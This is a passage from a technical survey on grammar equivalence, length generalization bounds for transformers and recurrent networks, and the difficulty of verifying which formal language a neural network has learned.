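| Unambiguous context-free grammars | listed as open | unknown |
| All context-free grammars | undecidable | a search finds every difference |
| Arbitrary programs | undecidable | a search may miss even a difference |

PSPACE-complete problems need only a polynomial amount of memory, but probably more than polynomial time. NEXPTIME-hard problems take more than polynomial time in the worst case. A finite automaton is unambiguous if no string has more than one accepting path. *Languages of Boundedly-Ambiguous Vector Addition Systems with States* (2025) reports that this condition is enough to reduce the time to polynomial. In a simple grammar, every rule begins with a symbol of the alphabet, and no placeholder has two rules that begin with the same symbol.

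A pushdown automaton is a machine with finitely many states and a stack, a memory in which it can add and remove symbols only at the top. It is deterministic if it never has a choice of moves. Deterministic pushdown automata accept many languages, including a^n b^n and the Dyck languages. In 1997, Géraud Sénizergues announced that an algorithm can decide whether two of these automata are equivalent, which had been a famous open question. His full proof was 159 pages long, and Makarov still considers the simplified versions complicated.

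Containment is harder to decide than equivalence. Clemente (2020) notes in *On the Complexity of the Universality and Inclusion Problems* that no algorithm can always tell whether the language of one deterministic context-free grammar contains that of another. Anyone judging a learner that sees only positive examples might want to check this, since the learner's main danger is guessing a language that strictly contains the target.

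Even finding a difference between the languages of two arbitrary programs can be impossible, because a program that has not yet accepted a string may still accept it later. More generally, Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of a program's language from its code. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, takes the theorem to mean that in general we can't understand anything about that language.

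### The unambiguous case

A context-free grammar is unambiguous if every string it generates has only one derivation tree, a diagram of which rules produced which parts of the string. Makarov observes that all known proofs of undecidability use extremely ambiguous grammars, and G is one of these. In /Aa-/Aa-/aaB/, the machine fails to move in the first step and jumps two cells in the second. G can generate the string through either error, so the string has at least two derivation trees.

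With an unambiguous grammar, one can count strings by counting trees. For balanced brackets, the rules S → (S)S and S → ε are unambiguous. They generate 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pairs of brackets. Let y be the infinite sum 1 + x + 2x² + 5x³ + 14x⁴ + …, in which each of these numbers multiplies a power of x. The two rules then translate into the equation

y = 1 + xy²

Any unambiguous grammar yields equations like this. Makarov describes a 1966 method of Semenov's that uses a decision procedure for statements about real numbers to tell whether two such systems have the same solution. This determines whether the two grammars generate equally many strings with each combination of symbol counts. If one language is known to contain the other, equal counts mean the languages are the same. Every language is contained in the set of all strings, so it is decidable whether an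 unambiguous grammar generates all strings. The same question is undecidable for context-free grammars in general. Clemente gives an algorithm for the unambiguous case that needs only polynomial memory, and *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (Balaji, Clemente and colleagues, 2023) improves on that bound.

When neither language is known to contain the other, counting is not enough. For example, Makarov points out that {a, ab} and {a, ba} have the same counts but are different languages. Makarov also shows that replacing the numbers with matrices, whose products depend on their order, doesn't solve the general problem without serious modification. A companion paper, *Cocke–Younger–Kasami–Schwartz–Zippel algorithm and relatives* (Makarov, 2022), gives an algorithm that compares two unambiguous grammars on all strings of a given length n in time polynomial in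 n, although the number of such strings grows exponentially. To decide equivalence with this algorithm, one would still need to know at which length to stop.

Makarov described the general question as open in 2022 and expected equivalence to be decidable. wiki_research, an online collection of research notes, also lists it as open in *Context free grammar unambiguous equivalence problem*. That status could change quickly, or may already have changed. On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*).

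Even a positive answer would be of limited use for judging learners, because no algorithm can tell whether a given grammar is unambiguous, so someone would have to guarantee that it is. Requiring learners to produce unambiguous grammars can also make the grammars much larger. *A Lower Bound on Unambiguous Context Free Grammars via Communication Complexity* (2024) uses doubling rules like those above to write a small ambiguous grammar for a language, and the unambiguous grammar it gives for the same language is doubly exponentially larger.

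One restriction that looks more promising requires that any two strings generated by the same placeholder can replace each other in every context. The grammar S → aSb, S → ab, which generates the non-empty strings of the form a^n b^n, meets this condition. *Decision problems for Clark-congruential languages* (Kanazawa and Kappé, 2018) proves that equivalence is decidable for such grammars. These grammars interest researchers in grammatical inference because the condition is close to the one that makes Clark and Eyraud's substitutable languages learnable.

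### The learner and the judge

A learner can still identify the context-free languages from an informant, because learning by enumeration doesn't require comparing two grammars. But a judge who has a grammar for the target may be unable to confirm that the learner's guess describes the same language, even though searching through strings will eventually reveal a wrong guess.

The judge can, however, be right in the limit, as Gold's and Putnam's procedure is for the halting problem, by answering "equivalent" until a search finds a string that only one of the grammars generates. But the learner may still change its guess, and the judge may change its verdict on the current guess.

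The difficulty of the judge's task depends on the target. If the target is a^n b^n, an algorithm can decide whether any given context-free grammar generates it, because a^n b^n is a bounded language. No algorithm can do this when the target is the set of all strings over two or more symbols, even though that language is simpler and a one-state DFA recognizes it. (The records in the proof use more than two symbols, but two are enough to encode them.) An experimenter who chooses a bounded target can therefore, in principle, check a learner's grammar exactly.

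The judge's task is also easier if the learner outputs only DFAs or other grammars whose equivalence is decidable. The judge doesn't need to compare grammars at all if someone has already proved that the learner always ends with a correct guess, as for enumeration. A trained neural network poses a further problem because it supplies no grammar to compare. Computational Complexity remarks that for the most part we can only look at its inputs and outputs.

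### Proofs for particular pairs

Even so, people often prove that two particular grammars are equivalent. For balanced brackets, we can compare the unambiguous grammar above with a second grammar whose rules are S → SS, S → (S) and S → ε. The second grammar clearly generates only balanced strings. It also generates all of them, because the first bracket in any non-empty balanced string has a partner, so the string has the form (u)v, where u and v are shorter balanced strings. The rule S → SS separates (u) from v, and the same argument applies to u and v. The first grammar generates the same strings, since its rule S → (S)S produces the form (u)v.

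Many proofs like this one can exist even though equivalence is undecidable, but no single proof system can cover every case. Suppose a system could prove every true equivalence between context-free grammars and no false one, with proofs that a program could check. A program could then decide whether any two grammars are equivalent by alternately checking the next possible proof and testing the next possible string on both grammars. If the grammars were equivalent, it would eventually find a proof, and if they weren't, it would eventually find a string that only one of them generates. Since no program can decide equivalence, any system that has checkable proofs and proves only true equivalences must leave some equivalent pairs without a proof.

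Another option is to test for a stricter kind of sameness. Two grammars whose rules all begin with a symbol of the alphabet are bisimilar if, whatever symbol one can produce next, the other can produce too, and what remains to be generated in each then matches in the same way. If every placeholder has a rule, bisimilar grammars generate the same language. Poças and colleagues report that bisimilarity is decidable for context-free grammars in at most doubly exponential time. However, grammars that fail the test may still generate the same language. For example, one grammar might have a single starting rule that produces a and allows either b or c to follow, while another has two starting rules, one for a followed by b and one for a followed by c. Both generate {ab, ac}, but they aren't bisimilar, because after the a the first can still produce either b or c, while the second can produce only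 the symbol set by its starting rule. Poças and colleagues apply the idea to simple grammars in a compiler, which has to check whether two descriptions of a communication protocol are equivalent.

### How comparison tools cope

Schmellenkamp and colleagues tested a comparison tool on 55,667 grammars that students had submitted for 67 exercises in two teaching systems, AutomataTutor and Iltis. To prove two grammars equivalent, the tool checks whether they differ only in the names of placeholders and the order of rules, rewrites both into more standard forms, and applies the algorithm for bounded languages where it can. To prove them different, it mainly compares them on all strings of up to 15 symbols. It also checks whether only one of the languages is empty or finite, and whether their strings can contain the same numbers of each symbol.

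The tool proved all but 7 of the 45,458 wrong answers wrong, and 9,113 of the 10,209 correct answers correct, or about 89%. Correct answers were harder to prove, as expected, because a single string can show that two grammars differ, while proving them equivalent requires an argument about all strings. The tool also groups grammars it can prove equivalent to each other, so a teacher would have to check only 260 by hand to classify the whole collection.

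Short strings exposed most of the errors, and many showed up in strings of four symbols or fewer. But in one exercise on brackets, the shortest string that distinguished a student's grammar from the solution had 22 symbols. Schmellenkamp and colleagues say that many teaching systems only look for a counterexample and often treat an answer as correct if they don't find one, sometimes wrongly. An earlier tool by Creus and Godoy can prove only that grammars differ. Another, by Madhavan and colleagues, can also prove that they are equivalent, but it is guaranteed to give an answer only for LL grammars, a restricted kind that suits simple parsers.

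More than half of the languages in the exercises were bounded, so an exact procedure existed for them, though the 30-second time limit sometimes stopped it before it finished. On one bounded language, the strings a^n b^m c^p in which n equals m or p, this procedure alone confirmed 208 of 226 correct answers, and rewriting raised the total to 222. The tool did worse on an exercise with three kinds of bracket, whose language is not bounded, and left 31 of 306 correct answers unconfirmed.

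These results are encouraging for anyone comparing small grammars that people wrote for the same purpose. The rewriting rules work because students tend to have the same few ideas. Schmellenkamp and colleagues designed the rules after studying one of the three sets of answers, and the rules also worked well on the other two, but those came from students too. A grammar that a program has inferred from examples may look nothing like the target grammar, and then rewriting would probably confirm fewer correct guesses.

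## How much training data guarantees correct generalization to longer strings

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, connect the lack of any bound on data to the undecidability of equivalence. They consider a learner that receives every string up to some length N, each labelled as in or out of the target language, and ask how large N must be for the learner to classify all longer strings correctly. They prove that a sufficient N can be computed from the size of the target's description if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same language.

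In machine learning, "length generalization" means correct behaviour on strings longer than any in the training data. Developers want it because training on long inputs is expensive and long examples are rare. In Gold's terms, the learner has an informant that presents the strings in order of length, and identification in the limit means that for every target there is some length N such that seeing all strings up to length N is enough for the learner to generalize correctly to longer ones.

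### The simplest hypothesis that fits

Chen and colleagues study a learner that tries descriptions from smallest to largest and outputs the first one that fits the labelled strings. This is identification by enumeration with a sorted list. If size means length in bits, it is also a case of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which is to choose the hypothesis that minimizes its own length plus the length of the data encoded with it. Here every candidate must reproduce the labels exactly, so only its own length matters. Other measures of size, such as the number of states of a DFA, also work if a program can compute them and only finitely many descriptions have any given size.

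The length complexity N(c) is the smallest length n such that any two different languages with descriptions of size at most c disagree on some string of length at most n. It is always finite because there are only finitely many such pairs.

This learner generalizes correctly from the labels of all strings up to length N(c) if the target has size at most c. The target fits the data, so the learner outputs a description no larger than the target's. If that description were for a different language, the two languages would disagree on some string of length at most N(c), and the description would not fit the data.

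No learner can guarantee correct generalization from shorter training strings. For any shorter length, there are two different languages of size at most c with the same labelled strings up to that length. Every learner makes the same guess for both, so it is wrong about at least one. This half of the proof applies to neural networks as well as enumeration.

N(c) describes the worst case, and many targets need far shorter strings. For example, the grammar with 95 rules generates every string of a's except the one of length 2^30. If the target is all strings of a's, the learner guesses it early and never changes its guess. It makes the same guess when the target is the language with the missing string, and is wrong until it has seen more than a billion strings.

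### A computable bound exists only if equivalence is decidable

That N(c) is finite does not mean that anyone can calculate it, or even calculate some larger number. Suppose a program F does compute, for every c, a number at least as large as N(c). One can then decide whether two descriptions p and q are equivalent:

1. Let c be the larger of their sizes, and compute F(c).
2. Test every string up to length F(c) on both.
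3. If they disagree about any string, they describe different languages. If they agree about all of them, they describe the same one, because two different languages of size at most c would have disagreed by now.

The converse also holds. Given an algorithm that decides equivalence, one can compute N(c) exactly:

1. List all pairs of descriptions of size at most c.
2. Use the algorithm to discard the equivalent pairs.
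3. For each remaining pair, try strings in order of length until the two disagree. This search always ends, because the languages differ.
4. Take the longest of the strings found in this way. Its length is N(c).

Without an algorithm for equivalence, the search in step 3 would run forever on the first equivalent pair.

Enumeration identifies context-free grammars from an informant, so a sufficient N exists for every grammar. But their equivalence is undecidable, so by this result no computable function of the grammar's size gives a sufficient N. Chen and colleagues show that this is true even for linear grammars.

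This is much stronger than the earlier result that context-free grammars have no polynomial characteristic samples, because it rules out every bound computable from the size of the target.

### Telling the learner how large the target can be

In finite identification, the learner makes a single guess, which must be correct. This is possible only if, for every target language, some finite amount of training data rules out all but one hypothesis. Even the class of all finite languages does not meet this condition.

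Suppose the learner is given an upper bound c on the target's size. If a computable bound F exists, the learner can wait until it has all strings up to length F(c), output the simplest description that fits them, and stop with a guarantee that the description is correct.

Chen and colleagues prove that finite identification with this extra information is possible only if a computable bound exists. The argument, slightly simplified, starts with a learner that can identify languages this way. We tell the learner c and run it on the data for each description of size at most c, noting how long the strings have to get before it commits to a guess. The largest of these lengths is a bound on N(c), because if two different languages of size at most c agreed on all strings up to that length, the learner would commit to the same guess for both.

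So for DFAs, it is possible to tell when a learner has seen enough data, provided that the number of states is guaranteed. For context-free grammars, a guarantee about the size does not help in general. For any one size, some N is enough, and a program could simply contain that number, but no program can find a sufficient N for every size.

### Deterministic finite automata

For DFAs over two symbols, Chen and colleagues prove that strings up to length 2c − 2 are enough, where c is the number of states in the smallest DFA for the target.

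As in a characteristic sample, the learner needs beginnings that cover every state and transition, and endings that tell the states apart. Beginnings of up to c symbols are enough, because c − 1 symbols can reach any state and one more follows each transition. The empty ending separates accepting states from rejecting ones, which gives two groups. Each additional symbol allowed in the endings splits at least one more group, until every state is separate. Endings of up to c − 2 symbols are therefore enough, so a beginning and an ending together have at most c + (c − 2) = 2c − 2 symbols.

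| States | Sufficient length | Binary strings up to that length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 511 |
| 10 | 18 | 524,287 |
| 20 | 38 | about 5.5 × 10^11 |
| 40 | 78 | about 6.0 × 10^23 |

For two-state DFAs, training strings shorter than length two are not enough to guarantee correct generalization. The language of even-length strings and the language that contains only the empty string both have two-state DFAs, and the shortest strings on which they differ have length two.

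The required length grows slowly, but the number of strings doubles with each symbol added to the length. Most of these strings are redundant. For ten states, a helpful teacher can choose 189 of the 524,287 strings and still determine the machine for a learner that merges states. The last column gives the number of strings needed when there is no teacher and the learner takes every string up to the required length.

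### Describing what transformers compute

The language of strings with an even number of a's has a two-state DFA, so the simplest-DFA learner identifies it from seven strings. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, are known to generalize poorly on this language. The number of states is evidently a poor measure of how simple a language is for a transformer.

In each layer of a transformer, a mechanism called attention computes, for every position in the string, a weighted average of information from the positions up to and including it. With equal weights, this average gives the share of positions that have some property, which is a way of counting. In 2024 Andy Yang and David Chiang used this observation to define a small programming language, C-RASP. Each line of a C-RASP program computes, for every position in the string, either a count or a yes-or-no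 answer. A program can add, subtract and compare counts, and it accepts the string if the last answer is "yes" at the final position.

Here is a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep, adapted from Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*:

1. open = the number of opening brackets so far
2. close = the number of closing brackets so far
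3. fine = "open − close is at least 0 and at most 4"
4. bad = the number of positions so far at which "fine" is false
5. accept = "bad is 0, and open equals close"

On the string `())(`, open minus close is 1, 0, −1 and 0 at the four positions. "Bad" becomes 1 at the third position and stays at 1, so the program rejects the string even though it has as many open brackets as close brackets. The program has depth two because line 4 counts positions by a property that itself depends on counts. Each level of counting corresponds roughly to one layer of a transformer.

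The usual classification of languages doesn't predict which ones C-RASP can define. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) shows that C-RASP can define a^n b^n c^n, which is not context-free, but cannot define the set of strings with an even number of a's, which is regular. The paper's version of C-RASP also lets programs use some information about positions, which allows them to define the set of even-length strings made up only of a's.

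### A guarantee in the limit

Huang and colleagues prove a result for transformers that parallels Gold's positive result. Many transformers have separate weights for each position, so longer strings require a different network with more weights. They therefore define a Limit Transformer, a mathematical object that handles strings of every length with numbers of fixed precision. They consider Limit Transformers that use positions only through patterns that repeat at a fixed interval and through relations between positions within a fixed distance of each other.

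Their learner is an idealized procedure. For each n, it considers the transformers for inputs of up to n symbols that reproduce the target exactly on all inputs up to length n/2, and picks one whose penalty is as small as possible, or nearly so. The penalty rises with the number of layers, the precision, the size of the weights, and any attention between distant positions that depends only on where they are.

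If a Limit Transformer of this kind computes the target, then for every large enough n, every transformer the procedure chooses is correct on all inputs up to length n, even though the procedure only checked inputs up to length n/2. The proof resembles the one for enumeration, because the bounded penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms and each wrong one eventually fails on some input. The guarantee covers every C-RASP program of the permitted kind, since each has such a Limit Transformer.

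In Huang and colleagues' experiments, expressibility in C-RASP predicted well whether real transformers would generalize to longer strings. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of 17 regular languages, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the other four. But like Gold's theorem, this one gives no bound on how large n has to be, and Huang and colleagues list finding a practical bound as an open problem.

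*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering. These transformers can in principle simulate any Turing machine, but Kraus and colleagues show that if the alphabet is finite, the guarantee covers only problems in TC0, the class that circuits with a fixed number of layers of counting gates can solve. A simulation has to look up what it last wrote in a given memory cell, and C-RASP has no general way to do this.

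The remedy is to give each cell its own symbol, so that the alphabet grows with the problem, and to record changes to cells instead of their values. If a cell starts at 0 and the record contains more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1, so a transformer can determine its value by counting. With this format the guarantee covers every Turing machine, though again only in the limit.

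### Bounds for shallow programs

Chen and colleagues were the first to give explicit bounds for parts of C-RASP. Their one-layer programs accept a string of length n with k ones if ak − bn − d > 0, where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T and a is positive. With a = 2, b = 1 and d = 0, a program accepts strings with more ones than zeros. Strings up to a length proportional to T² are enough to identify such a program. The length scales with T² because two programs' thresholds b/a can differ by as little as 1/T², and the string must be long enough for this difference to outweigh the constants d.

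In their two-layer programs, the first layer has K tests, each marking the positions at which the share of ones so far exceeds some threshold. The second layer counts the positions each test marked and combines these counts to decide whether to accept the string. For example, a program might accept a string if ones are in the majority so far at more than two thirds of its positions. For these programs, the sufficient length is at most T raised to a power proportional to K. Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, but they guess that the required length does grow about as fast as T^K.

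These two-layer programs can compare shares, but they cannot test a count against a constant. The bracket program uses such a test when it checks that open − close is at most 4. Yang and colleagues prove that no program of this restricted kind defines the balanced brackets of bounded depth.

### No computable bound from depth two

Yang and colleagues (ICML 2026) prove that once constants are allowed, no computable function of a C-RASP program's size gives a sufficient training length, even for programs of depth two.

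Where the proof for grammars uses the halting problem, theirs uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a solution. Yang and colleagues turn any Diophantine equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if and only if the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers:

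1. They break the equation up into small ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z.
2. They represent the value of each variable by the number of times its symbol occurs. A program can then check x + y = z with a single comparison of counts.
3. For x · y = z, they use strings that begin with n x's, followed by m copies of a block. The block consists of n z's, one y, n Z's and one Y, where the capitals are extra symbols.
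4. They join the strings for all the small equations, with a separator between them, and require each variable to have the same count wherever it occurs.

For 2 · 3 = 6, the string in step 3 is xx followed by three copies of zzyZZY, so it contains two x's, three y's and six z's. The program can only count from the beginning of the string, so it uses the capitals to check that every block has the right length. At every y, the number of z's minus the number of Z's must equal the number of x's. At every Y, the numbers of z's and Z's must be equal, which in effect resets the count for the next block. A few further comparisons enforce the order of the symbols.

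If an algorithm could decide whether two C-RASP programs are equivalent, it could determine whether the equation has a solution by comparing the finished program with one that rejects every string. No such algorithm can exist, so by Chen and colleagues' lemma there is no computable bound either.

The classical equation x² = 61y² + 1 gives an idea of the lengths involved. Its smallest solution with positive y is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The C-RASP program for this equation is short, but it accepts no string with fewer than three billion billion symbols, because the string must contain x² copies of one symbol. On all shorter strings, the program behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

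The result also holds for transformers that round numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except within attention, because these transformers define the same languages as C-RASP.

### Transformers with fixed precision

Real hardware rounds within attention too. If only one position in a million has some property, its share of the average may round to zero. A transformer that rounds everywhere can therefore count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues show that such transformers correspond to C-RASP programs that add counts and compare them with constants but never subtract one count from another. These programs can check whether a string has at least 1,000 a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's.

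This class has a computable bound, which is exponential in the size of the program or the network. For any two programs, a third, not much larger, accepts the strings on which they disagree. Yang and colleagues prove that any program that accepts at least one string accepts one of at most exponential length, so two programs that differ must disagree on some string of at most exponential length. They also show that this bound cannot be improved in general. For example, the program "exactly 1,000,000 a's" needs only 20 binary digits for its constant, but the only string it accepts has a million symbols.

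This bound looks much worse than the one for DFAs partly because of how size is measured. A DFA that accepts only the string of exactly a million a's has more than a million states, so learning it also requires very long strings. C-RASP has a much shorter description of the same language.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that a sample of exponential size is enough for programs of this kind, although some of its strings still have to be exponentially long. A sample containing every string up to that length would be doubly exponential in size. The smaller sample is enough because any two of these programs that differ do so on some string with a short compressed form, in which repeated parts appear once with the number of repetitions. Few strings have such a form. For example, there are more than 10^301 strings of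 a's and b's with up to 1,000 symbols, but only 501,501 of them consist of some a's followed by some b's. The same result holds for programs of depth one that may subtract counts.

Zetzsche and colleagues use this to explain an exception to the link between C-RASP and generalization. C-RASP cannot define the language of strings with an even number of a's, but it can define the version limited to at most 100 a's. Transformers should therefore eventually generalize on the limited version, but in experiments they don't. The program for it has to list every permitted number, 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 100, and the bound on the sample is exponential in the length of this list. A program for "more than 100 a's" only has to contain the number 100, and transformers generalize on this language almost perfectly.

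The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound on the number of examples doesn't show that the long list makes that many necessary. A DFA for the even numbers up to 100 has 102 states, and a learner that merges states could identify it from at most 20,705 well-chosen strings. If transformers do need vastly more, the cause is how they represent the language rather than the language itself.

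### A few long strings or many short ones

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) drops the assumption that the learner sees every string up to some length. The learner instead receives a random sample of strings up to length K. In return, the paper requires only that the learner be right with high probability on random strings of any greater length, so the learner may still be wrong about rare ones.

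Henry and colleagues also show that a DFA can track whether two fixed-precision transformers have disagreed yet, and that this DFA never returns to a state it has left. They give an upper bound on the length C of its longest chain of states in terms of the two networks' sizes. Some disagreements may only show up at the end of this chain. With an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol moves the DFA forward with probability at least 1/s, unless the DFA has already reached a state it can never leave.

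In the worst case for two symbols and a chain of 20 steps, a random string of 20 symbols has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the end of the chain, while a random string of 40 symbols reaches it more than half the time. Doubling the length of the strings thus reduces the number needed by a factor of several hundred thousand. No number of strings shorter than the chain guarantees correct generalization, and strings much longer than s · C bring little further benefit.

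Henry and colleagues tested this with ordinary training on three families of tasks, such as detecting whether every letter of an alphabet has occurred. They kept only the runs where the network fitted its training data perfectly, and tested on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings did greatly reduce the number of examples needed, and more complex targets needed both more and longer strings. The size of the trained network mattered less than the bounds suggest. The constants in the bounds are too large to give a realistic number for any particular network, but developers can use the theory to decide how to divide a training budget.

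### What the idealized learners leave out

Nobody trains a network by going through all programs in order of size. Even finding the smallest DFA that fits a given sample is NP-hard. Huang and colleagues' procedure requires a perfect fit and minimizes a penalty that standard training does not include, though they argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the penalty's most unusual term small. Henry and colleagues analyse a learner that draws random weights until a network fits the data, and they regard it as an imperfect stand-in for gradient training.

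Even when the training strings are long enough for the simplest-hypothesis learner to succeed, gradient training may find weights that fit all of them using a shortcut that fails on longer strings. The upper bounds in this section therefore don't guarantee that a trained network will generalize correctly to longer strings.

The lower bounds are more robust because they apply to every learner. Yang and colleagues suggest that these bounds help explain why trained transformers always seem to fail at some length, because the strings needed for perfect generalization may be too long for any training set. This explanation seems to fit complex targets better than simple ones. When the target has a five-line program, the simplest-hypothesis learner only has to rule out programs that are no larger, and short strings may well be enough to do that. If a transformer fails on such a target, the more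 likely reason is that training favours some other hypothesis.

Little is known about which hypotheses training favours. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) derives bounds on the number of examples from which a large transformer can learn a given C-RASP program. It notes that no experiment has yet tested how the loss landscape (how training error varies with the weights) affects length generalization. Chen and colleagues leave open how to define partial length generalization, such as being correct on strings up to ten times the training length. That would be enough for most uses of a network, and the impossibility results for exact learning don't rule it out.

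## What language a neural network has learned, and what finite tests show

Testing whether a network is correct on strings up to ten times the training length requires a rule for what counts as correct on a single string. Gold's learner outputs a grammar, which either generates a given string or doesn't, but a trained network outputs probabilities. An experimenter has to choose how to turn those probabilities into a language, and the same network can pass under one rule and fail under another.

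### From probabilities to a language

Under the obvious rule, which counts a string as part of the language if the network gives it a probability above zero, almost every network has the same language, the set of all strings. This is because networks usually compute their final probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each symbol's score and divides by the total, and no power of e is zero. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, consider this an advantage for modelling real language, because designers of other models have to remove zero probabilities by hand.

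A fixed threshold above zero has the opposite defect, because it always makes the language finite. The probabilities of all strings add up to at most one, so no more than a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or higher. Suppose a source generates a^n b^n with the rules S → aSb, used with probability 0.7, and S → ε, used with probability 0.3. The string a^n b^n has probability 0.3 · 0.7^n, which falls below one in a million at n = 36. At this threshold, a network that reproduced the source perfectly would count as having learned only the strings up to n = 35.

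The sum can also be less than one, because a network may give some of its probability to sequences that never end. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, give the example of a coin whose first toss is fair. After heads, the coin shows heads forever, while after tails, each further step is equally likely to bring another tail or the end. Half of the probability goes to the endless run of heads, so the probabilities of the finite strings sum to only one half. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues show that training can converge to a network with this defect, and that no algorithm can detect it in every case.

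Experimenters therefore often apply a small probability threshold to single symbols. At each point in a string, the network must give every symbol that can come next, including the end marker, a probability above the threshold, and every other symbol a probability at or below it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) uses a threshold of 0.005 for bracket languages. This works for small alphabets but would not work for English, because many sentences can continue with thousands of different words, and at most 199 words can each have a probability above 0.005.

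For languages such as a^n b^n, Lan and colleagues measure accuracy only on the predictable symbols. In a^n b^n, these are the n − 1 b's that follow the first b, and then the end marker. The network is right at one of these n steps if it gives the correct symbol a probability above one half.

A model that always predicts b once it has read a b scores 99.9% at n = 1000, because it gets 999 b's right and only the end marker wrong. Yet it never ends a string that contains a b, so it cannot generate a single non-empty string of the language. It has not learned to count, which is the only difficult thing about a^n b^n. With a pass mark of 99.5%, it fails at n = 100, where it scores 99%, but passes at every n from 200 upwards. The test therefore gets easier as the strings get longer, when it should get harder. Lan and colleagues describe such a model themselves and warn that a large enough test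 set hides its errors.

A network can score perfectly on the predictable symbols and still give probability to symbols that can't occur. No string of a^n b^n begins with b, but the first symbol isn't scored because it could be either a or the end marker. A network could therefore give b a probability of 40% at the start without lowering its score.

*Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by training networks to classify strings. Each network reads a whole string, outputs the probability that it belongs to the language, and accepts the string if this probability is at least 1/2. The network therefore defines an exact language, because it accepts or rejects every string, whatever its length. But the training data must now include strings from outside the language, as an informant does, and someone has to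 choose them. Random strings of a's and b's hardly ever look like a^n b^n, so a network could reject nearly all of them without counting. Butoi and colleagues therefore draw half of their candidate negative strings at random and make the other half by editing strings of the language, usually in only a few places.

An experimenter who knows the source can also compare the network's probabilities with the true ones. For the source above, an ideal code needs 2.94 bits per string on average, and a code based on the network's probabilities needs more if they are wrong. But only about one string in 63,000 from this source has more than 30 a's. If the network's code used ten extra bits on each of these, the average would rise by less than 0.0002 bits, so a nearly perfect match with the source is almost no evidence of how well the network handles long strings.

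Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that if we could, we probably wouldn't need a network to recognize them. A formal language, by contrast, is defined exactly, so the only uncertainty is about which language the network has learned.

### Why no algorithm can compare two recurrent networks

Chen, Gilroy and colleagues prove that even when everyone agrees on a rule, no algorithm can compare every recurrent network with exact arithmetic to the target, or to another network. Such a network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a fixed number of values from each step to the next. At each step it computes weighted sums of the old values, adds a term that depends on the symbol, and replaces negative results with zero.

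Like the proof for grammars, this one uses the halting problem. It relies on a result from 1995, when Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that such networks can simulate any Turing machine at a rate of one machine step per symbol. Choose a machine and build a network as follows:

1. The alphabet contains only a. With each a it reads, the network carries out one more step of the machine, which starts on an empty tape.
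2. The difference between two of the network's values is 1 at the step at which the machine halts and 0 at every other step.
3. The network's score for a is always 0, and its score for the end marker is this difference.

While the difference is 0, softmax assigns probability 1/2 to the symbol a and 1/2 to the end marker. If the machine halts, the probability of the end marker rises at that step to e/(e + 1), or about 73%. This network therefore gives every string the same probability as a trivial network that always assigns 1/2 to both symbols if and only if the machine runs forever. An algorithm that could decide whether two such networks are equivalent would solve the halting problem.

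The argument also works for languages without probabilities. Suppose the network accepts a string if it assigns more than half of the probability to the end marker after that string. Then it accepts no strings if the machine runs forever, and exactly one if the machine halts. For the five-state machine that runs for about 47 million steps, the accepted string has about 47 million a's, and on all shorter strings the network behaves exactly like the trivial network.

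The simulation stores the machine's tape in the digits of the network's values, so it needs more digits as the tape fills. Real hardware stores each value in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a recurrent network with D values of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. This makes equivalence decidable, but that helps little in practice, because even eight values of 32 bits allow about 10^77 states.

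Fixed precision also changes which language the network accepts. No DFA accepts exactly a^n b^n, so no recurrent network with fixed precision does either. For example, a counter stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number stops increasing at 16,777,216, because adding 1 rounds back to the same number. Anyone who says that a recurrent network has learned a^n b^n must therefore mean an idealized network with the same weights and exact arithmetic, and equivalence is undecidable in general for such networks.

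### The cost of verifying a transformer

A transformer keeps values for every position in the string, so its memory grows with the input and it is not simply a finite automaton. Most results concern the emptiness problem, which is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any string. This is the special case of equivalence in which the other network rejects every string. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) explains why emptiness is a good baseline for verification. For example, checking that a transformer accepts only inputs in which every key is immediately followed by a value amounts to deciding whether it accepts any string that breaks this rule.

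| Transformer | Emptiness problem |
|---|---|
| Attention averaged over the highest-scoring positions, number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| Two layers, softmax attention, no information about positions, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Fixed precision, arbitrary information about positions | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Each attention head picks a single position | EXPSPACE-complete |
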